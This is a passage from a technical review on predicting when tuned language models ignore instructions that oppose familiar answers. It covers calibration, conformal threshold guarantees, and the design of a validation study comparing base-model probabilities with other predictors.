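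| Source of the labelled questions | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Natural Questions (also factual) | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The gap roughly tripled for Llama when the questions came from a different setting, but it didn't grow for GPT-4o-mini. So a threshold chosen in one setting sometimes works in another. Nobody can tell in advance whether it will without labelled examples from the new setting.

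Bakman and colleagues also found that a prompt urging the model to be confident made many of the scores worse at detecting errors. Typos and earlier chat messages mostly had little effect. Changing an assistant's standing instructions could therefore make an old threshold unreliable, even if the model and users stay the same.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a larger failure, in classifiers that use a video model's internal state to predict whether the model has seen enough to answer. On a new benchmark, accuracy was 14% at the old threshold and 87% at a threshold chosen on the new data. These figures add up to about 100%, so the classifier may have given nearly every case one label at the old threshold and the opposite label at the new one. The 87% therefore doesn't prove that the classifier still ranked cases correctly on the new benchmark.

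### Setting a threshold from labelled prompts

A developer can avoid most of these problems by collecting examples from the setting where they will use the flag. The prompts should be real or realistic and include the unusual instructions the assistant will receive. For each prompt, the developer measures P0, runs the tuned model with the instruction in place, and records whether the answer is an override. The run should use the same chat template and sampling settings as the finished product.

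Next, the developer splits the prompts at random into two sets, one for fitting and one for testing. Paraphrases of the same question should stay in the same set, and so should repeated answers to one prompt. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of items in the fitting set, and the results will look too good.

The fitting set supplies the curve that turns P0 into a risk. Logistic regression assumes an S-shaped curve like Rana's and estimates only two numbers, so it works with fairly little data. Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as P0 rises. Suppose the override rate is 25% for 100 prompts with a P0 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 19% for 100 prompts between 0.6 and 0.8. Isotonic regression would give both groups the average, 22%. It can follow the flat stretch in Rana's data, which the logistic curve misses, but it needs more examples to be reliable.

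Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence five models stated on SimpleQA. The calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 68% to 1.5%, and its Behavioral Alignment Score rose from −2.97 to 0.02. Fairly small labelled sets gave most of the benefit, at least for the one model on which they varied the size.

But a system that always declines to answer would score exactly 0, so the recalibrated confidence was barely more useful than never answering. Recalibration had stopped the confidence from doing harm without making it informative. The same could happen with P0. If the fitted risk stays between 1% and 3% for every prompt and the cost ratio is 0.1, no prompt will be flagged, even though the calibration may be excellent.

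Once the developer has fitted the curve, the cost ratio determines the threshold. The developer should then measure precision, recall and total cost on the test set, which was not used to choose the threshold. If the developer tries 50 thresholds and keeps the best, part of its apparent advantage is luck, and the developer needs new data to find out how much.

A recalibrated score may be no safer to use in a new setting than a raw one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested recalibrating token probabilities by how often a model's answers agree. When the method was transferred between two sets of maths problems, the recalibrated probabilities were less accurate than the raw ones, probably because the relation between token probability and agreement differed between the sets. So the recalibration curve needs refitting along with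 the threshold, which according to *Have I Seen Enough?* requires labels from the new setting.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that catches 90% of overrides in a labelled set may catch fewer in use because the labelled set is small. Conformal methods correct for this. They don't require a particular curve, and they work with any score, even a badly calibrated one.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for keeping an average loss below a chosen level α. To limit missed overrides, the developer takes n labelled prompts that ended in an override and counts how many have a P0 below each possible threshold. The right choice is the highest threshold for which:

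(missed overrides + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the chance that the threshold will miss the next override. With 99 overrides and α = 0.1, the threshold can miss at most nine, so it is set at the tenth-lowest P0. With nine overrides, it must catch them all. With fewer than nine, no threshold qualifies, and the method flags everything.

Collecting those overrides can require a lot of labelling. If an assistant ignores 2% of the relevant instructions, a developer needs about 450 labelled prompts to find nine overrides and about 5,000 to find 99.

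The guarantee also holds only on average over the labelled sets that the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have missed more than 10% on many of the splits.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this average guarantee with a stronger one, which keeps the loss below the target for all but a small share of labelled sets. The stronger guarantee typically needs more data and gives a more cautious threshold. For example, being 95% confident of missing no more than 10% of overrides requires at least 29 labelled overrides with none missed, since 0.9^29 is just below 0.05, while the average guarantee requires nine.

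A limit on false alarms is easier to set because compliant answers are usually plentiful. *ConformalGuard* uses the conformal approach to enforce such a limit. With 99 compliant prompts and a limit of 10%, the system flags a new prompt only if at most nine of the 99 have a P0 at least as high. Reviewers therefore see few compliant prompts, but the flag may still miss many overrides.

Precision is harder to guarantee. Lowering the threshold can never reduce the number of overrides caught, but it can raise or lower precision, and the original version of conformal risk control doesn't work for quantities that can move in both directions. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, gives a method that does work for them, which treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

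Suppose a developer wants a precision above 40%. For each threshold, the developer calculates the probability of seeing at least the observed number of overrides among the flagged prompts if the true precision were 40%. If this probability is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the threshold passes. With 22 overrides among 50 flagged prompts, the probability is 33%, so the threshold fails. With 220 among 500, it is about 4%, so the threshold passes, even though the observed precision is 44% in both cases.

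Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. One remedy is to test them in an order fixed beforehand, such as from highest to lowest, and stop at the first failure. The developer can then use any threshold that passed, and the 5% limit applies to the whole procedure. However, a very high threshold may flag so few prompts that the first test fails for lack of data, so the list should start somewhat lower.

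More recent work extends conformal risk control to losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a wide range of algorithms. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) show that with m candidate thresholds and n labelled cases, the loss can exceed its target by an amount that scales as √(log m / n). Going from 20 candidates to 100 therefore raises this amount by only about a quarter, while quadrupling the number of labelled cases halves it.

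All of these guarantees assume that future prompts resemble the labelled ones. Conformal risk control requires the next case and the labelled cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Learn then Test* requires all cases to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Both assumptions fail if users start asking different questions or the assistant is updated.

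Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when only the mix of prompts changes, as in the 95% and 5% example, the developer can correct for it by weighting each labelled prompt according to how much more or less common such prompts are in the new mix. Weighting can't fix the example with the better model, because there the same prompt leads to a different outcome, so the developer has to label new answers.

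For changes of an unknown kind, there is a proven limit on how much the miss rate can rise, but it is usually too loose to help. The limit is the sum of the total variation distances between each labelled case and the new one. With 99 labelled cases and a distance of just 0.01 for each, the guaranteed maximum miss rate rises from 10% to 109%, which is useless because no miss rate can exceed 100%.

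A single threshold can also hide large differences between groups of prompts. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used log-probabilities to decide when a model should decline a multiple-choice question, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. When they used a single threshold, a moderate shift in the mix of groups pushed the error rate above 10% for at least one group in up to 47% of trials.

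Setting a separate threshold for each topic and difficulty level removed the violations for two of the three models on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

Natural groups for overrides would be forbidden words, redefined terms and reversed labels, since the same P0 may well carry a different risk in each. But every group needs its own labelled overrides. With five kinds of instruction and a 2% override rate, a developer would have to label about 2,250 prompts to find nine overrides of each kind.

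## What has not been validated, and what a validation study needs

How well a threshold works depends on how well base P0 ranks prompts by the chance that the instruction will be ignored, and nobody appears to have tested that ranking. A proper test would measure P0 in a base model, count how often the tuned version of the same model ignores the instruction, and report an error rate, using prompts that weren't used to set the threshold. No published study seems to do all of this, though one may have gone unnoticed in such a crowded field.

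### The closest studies

*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) comes closest in form to a validation study. It sorted 194 questions by the log-probability a model gave the familiar answer, then counted how often the model gave a different answer taken from a document. An earlier section cited this result, by way of Wang, as evidence about base models. But in this paper "base model" means the model before the document has changed its weights, and all three models are tuned. The test also contains no instruction that the model could ignore, because the document (for example, a report that the UK's capital has moved to Birmingham) goes into the model's weights and not into the prompt.

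In Gemma 2B, the document's answer won 68% of the time in the quarter of questions with the weakest familiar answers and 16% in the quarter with the strongest. The overall rate was 53%, so the middle two quarters must have averaged about 64%, and nearly all of the drop came in the top quarter. In Mistral 7B, the rates in four groups of increasing strength were 55%, 59%, 58% and 19%, but the last group had only 16 questions. If questions in the same group count as ties, the AUROC is roughly 0.70 for Gemma and 0.55 for Mistral, and the Mistral figure is barely better than chance.

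| Study, and whose probability | Whose behaviour | Outcome | Held-out prompts? | Ranking power or error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rana: a tuned model | The same model | Forbidden word given | No | No, only the fit of a curve |
| Wang: base and tuned models | The same model each time | Lead lost by the right answer | No | No, only a slope |
| *ClashEval*: tuned models | The same model each time | Passage's answer adopted | No | No, only slopes |
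| Cheng and colleagues: tuned models | The same models after the weight change | Document's answer given | No | Success rates by group |
| McCoy and colleagues: GPT-2, a base model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Task done correctly | No | Accuracy by group |
| Tan and colleagues: base models | Their tuned versions | Answer factually correct | Main method fits nothing | Calibration error and Brier score |

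Only McCoy and Tan compare a base model's probability with a tuned model's behaviour, and neither counts ignored instructions.

### Choosing and prompting the models

The missing experiment needs pairs of base and tuned models from several families and in several sizes. The Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Mistral pairs that Wang used would be a good start. OLMo 2 would also be useful because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage of tuning, which could show at which stage base P0 stops predicting that an instruction will be ignored.

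One reason to include several model families is that tuning may change some more than others. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge. For each family, it listed the 50 most important connections inside each version, then divided the number of connections on both lists by the number on either list. This overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Base P0 might be a better warning sign in families where the tuned model keeps more of the base model's important connections.

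The same comparison shows why researchers should fix their definitions in advance. In all three families, the overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 connections but below 0.5 for the top 1,000, so anyone choosing the cut-off afterwards could have reported either high or low overlap. For base P0, the choices to fix include the threshold rule and what counts as an override.

Base models also need a suitable prompt. Jang and colleagues gave their base models three solved examples before each question, to distinguish failing to understand the task from failing to do it. Without such help, a base model may not start with the answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that base models wrote filler tokens first even when the prompt called for a short answer. A validation study should run the tuned model on the same plain text as well as in its chat format.

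A validation study would also benefit from recording the base model's probability for the familiar answer with the instruction present. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that base models rank the right response to an instruction above a response to some other instruction about as often as tuned models do, even when both probabilities are tiny. But ranking a recipe above a poem when the instruction asks for a recipe is much easier than the kind of comparison at issue here, such as ranking "forest" above "hospital" after a mention of doctors.

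### Varying the instruction

Each question should appear with several kinds of instruction. For "What is the capital of France?", one prompt could forbid the word "Paris", another could define "capital" as "largest port", and a third could ask for a false answer. P0 is the same for all three if the rest of the prompt doesn't change, so it can't predict any difference in their override rates.

Small changes in wording can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many test cases fail. They then made ten variants of each of 541 prompts. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but all ten variants in only about 78% of cases.

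The second figure is higher than the 66% we would expect if the model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each of the ten variants. Failures therefore seem to cluster on particular prompts, which a predictor might be able to identify. However, the instructions were mostly limits on length and format and were not chosen to oppose a habit.

An explicit instruction can remove nearly all the failures. Cheng and colleagues also put the documents directly in the prompt, and Gemma gave the document's answer to 63.8% of 130 questions. Adding an instruction to trust the document over what the model had learned raised the figure to 99.2%. That left one failure, which is too few to test any predictor.

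A validation study should test the curve on kinds of instruction left out of the fitting data, because a curve that works only on the kinds used to fit it would be of little use to a developer with a new one. Researchers could fit the curve on forbidden words, reversed labels and formatting rules, test it on redefined words, then repeat with each of the other kinds left out in turn. Wang's results show the need for this, since the habit's strength predicted interference for most redefinitions but not for opposites. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) makes a related point about conflicts between a passage and a model's memory. Much of the earlier evidence came from question answering, where the model is supposed to rely on the passage, and other tasks need different amounts of outside knowledge.

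### Scoring overrides separately

A validation study should score overrides separately from compliant answers and from other mistakes, such as answering "Lyon" when the prompt forbids "Paris". It should also count requests for clarification separately. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested redefined terms in digital logic and counted clarifications and refusals as correct when the prompt left something undefined.

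Cheng and colleagues used a looser rule that counted an answer as a success if the document's answer appeared anywhere in it, so "The document says Birmingham, but the capital is London" would pass. A wrong answer that named neither city would fail, although it isn't an override. When they asked Mistral to extract the relevant sentence before answering, its accuracy fell from 98.3% to 55% because the extraction sometimes cut off the answer. There is no reason to expect P0 to predict such failures.

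Following an instruction can also make an answer worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) banned items such as commas and colons from answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Models obeyed most of the bans more than 90% of the time, but their answers became less comprehensive and less useful. A rater who marks these answers only as "bad" would confuse this loss of quality with ignored instructions.

### The predictors that base P0 has to beat

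Base P0 could be useful if it ranks prompts better than competing predictors do, or if it adds information they lack. To test the second possibility, researchers can fit one model to the competing predictors alone and another to those predictors plus base P0, then compare the two models on held-out prompts. Base P0 could pass this test even if it does worse than tuned P0 on its own.

| Predictor | What it takes |
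|---|---|
| Base P0 | One run of the base model per question |
| Tuned P0 | One run of the tuned model per question |
| Log-odds of the familiar against the instructed answer | Scoring both answers, without the instruction |
| P1 | One run of the tuned model per question and instruction |
| A few test answers | Several runs per question and instruction |
| Word frequency | A word list |

Word frequency takes almost no compute to look up, so base P0 should at least predict better than it does. Cheng and colleagues checked this on 142 questions. The document's answer won 64% of the time when the familiar answer was a common word and 53% when it was a rarer one, which is the opposite of the expected direction. They compare this 11-point gap with the 52-point gap between the top and bottom quarters by log-probability, which is unfair to frequency because using the extreme quarters exaggerates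 the difference. Going by the published rates, splitting the questions into halves by log-probability would give a gap of 26 to 30 points, which is still clearly larger than the gap for frequency.

Unlike the other rivals, P1 will predict overrides extremely well for a trivial reason, because it is the chance of an override when a one-word answer is sampled without any adjustment. Cheng and colleagues' most impressive result has the same problem. They measured the familiar answer's lead before the weight change and how far the change shifted it, then predicted that the document's answer would win whenever the shift exceeded the lead. This was right for all 194 questions, but the lead minus the shift is the final lead, so they were only predicting that the answer with the higher final score would win.

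Multiple-choice questions show the same thing. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, the probability of the correct option separated a tuned model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999. A high AUROC was almost guaranteed, because an option with a probability above 0.5 is always the model's top choice. For base models, the AUROC was only 0.558 to 0.748, probably in part because of the filler tokens.

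The study should therefore include P1 as an upper limit on how well any forecast could rank the runs by risk. If many overrides come from prompts that each carry a 5% risk, even a perfect forecast can't identify which runs will fail.

### Running the prompt instead

For short answers, running the prompt a few times may take fewer resources than any forecast. Generating a one-word answer takes barely longer than computing P0, and base P0 requires a second model in memory. If a prompt ends in an override half the time, five test answers will reveal one 97% of the time. At an override rate of 5%, five answers will reveal one only 23% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 59 answers. P1 is better for such rare failures because a single run gives the probability directly.

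*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) used test answers in a similar way. It sampled several responses to each pair of instructions to find pairs that a model struggles to follow together. The scores from these samples became less closely related to failures as the number of instructions grew, partly because they covered only pairs. Test answers are most reliable when they come from the full prompt that users will send.

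Dong and colleagues compared several ways of making models more reliable, including some based on prediction. The best method generated several answers and kept one that passed a check. With it, the small Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama 3.3 70B. But the method needs an automatic checker, which is hard to build for redefined terms.

P0 most clearly saves computation when many instructions apply to the same questions. With 1,000 questions and 50 possible rules, P0 takes 1,000 runs, P1 takes 50,000, and generating five test answers per prompt takes 250,000.

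### Controls for length, quality and difficulty

A score can also seem to predict overrides because it tracks something else. If answers that break an instruction tend to be longer, adding up log-probabilities will separate them by length alone. A clumsy answer may also have a low probability even though it follows the instruction. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty scores can detect answers that break an instruction. To address these problems, they controlled for length and for how well the answer did the rest of the task, and tested easier and harder cases separately.

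The existing scores, including token probabilities and the models' ratings of their own answers, did poorly, especially when the errors were subtle. Classifiers that use the model's internal state did somewhat better but were still inadequate in harder cases. Heo and colleagues scored answers that the model had already written, so their results aren't direct evidence against P0. But they show that a probability that looks informative on an uncontrolled benchmark can be much less informative on a controlled one.

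The most important control for P0 is probably the number of acceptable alternatives, which tends to be lower when P0 is high. Researchers could have people list acceptable alternatives for each question, then compare prompts that have the same number of alternatives but differ in P0.

### How many prompts the study needs

The number of overrides matters more than the number of prompts. Suppose a tuned model ignores 5% of the instructions, so that 1,000 prompts give 50 overrides, and a threshold flags 35 of them. Recall is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of:

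1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.127

The true recall could therefore be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. The false-alarm rate is far more certain because it is estimated from the other 950 prompts. If it is 20%, the margin of error is only 2.5 points.

Narrowing the margin on recall to 5 points would take about 323 overrides, or nearly 6,500 prompts. A narrow margin is harder to reach when the study holds out kinds of instruction. If the 1,000 prompts cover five kinds equally, each has about ten overrides, and a recall of 70% within one kind has a margin of 28 points.

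Comparing predictors is even harder. Suppose tuned P0 catches 38 of the 50 overrides and base P0 catches 35. Six of these are caught only by tuned P0, and three only by base P0. If the two predictors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six to three would happen about half the time.

Overrides are even scarcer in strong models. Farajidizaji and Raina's ARC-Challenge test had 1,165 questions, and their largest model failed on 0.5% of them, or about six. Researchers can collect more overrides by choosing prompts with a high P0, as long as they reweight the results to match a realistic mix of prompts. Small models also produce plenty of overrides, but a threshold that works for them may not work for the models people use.

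### Long answers

So far, P0 has been the probability that a short answer consists of the familiar word. In a long answer, that word can appear anywhere. If "Paris" has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 50 places in an essay about France, it will appear in about 40% of essays, even though no single probability looks worrying.

One could instead estimate P0 for a whole essay by generating many essays without the instruction and counting how many mention Paris. Scoring the familiar word at every position in one essay takes less compute, but each probability depends on the text before it in that essay.

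A familiar pattern can also return late in an answer. For example, a contract summary might use a term in its special sense for two paragraphs, then revert to the everyday meaning. The first-word probability can't reveal this, so a study of long answers should record whether an override happens and where the first one occurs.

Redefined terms and formatting habits would be the most useful cases to study, because software can often enforce a ban on words directly. When Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden tokens in their game of Taboo, Gemma's success rate rose to 98.5%, from 91.2% when the prompt only listed the forbidden words. Blocking worked less well for gpt-oss without reasoning, which reached 82.5%.

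### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning first, so the first token of the answer may follow thousands of others. Its probability then depends mostly on where the reasoning ended up. If the reasoning concludes "the answer is Paris", the probability of "Paris" will be close to 1, and if it settles on another answer, the probability will be close to 0. The overall P0 is an average over all the chains the model might write:

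P0 = sum over all chains of (probability of the chain × probability of the familiar answer after it)

Summing over every possible chain is infeasible, so in practice P0 has to be estimated from a sample. But someone who generates 20 chains to estimate P0 could instead generate 20 chains with the instruction present and count the overrides.

A study could use less compute by measuring P0 with reasoning turned off and using it to predict what happens with reasoning turned on. The prediction may fail if reasoning corrects most habitual answers, whatever their P0. But McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview still decoded probable messages more accurately than improbable ones, so reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the influence of probability. This test would be simple to add to the main study, which would measure one P0 from the base model and one from the tuned model without reasoning,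 then count overrides in the tuned model's final answers with reasoning turned on.
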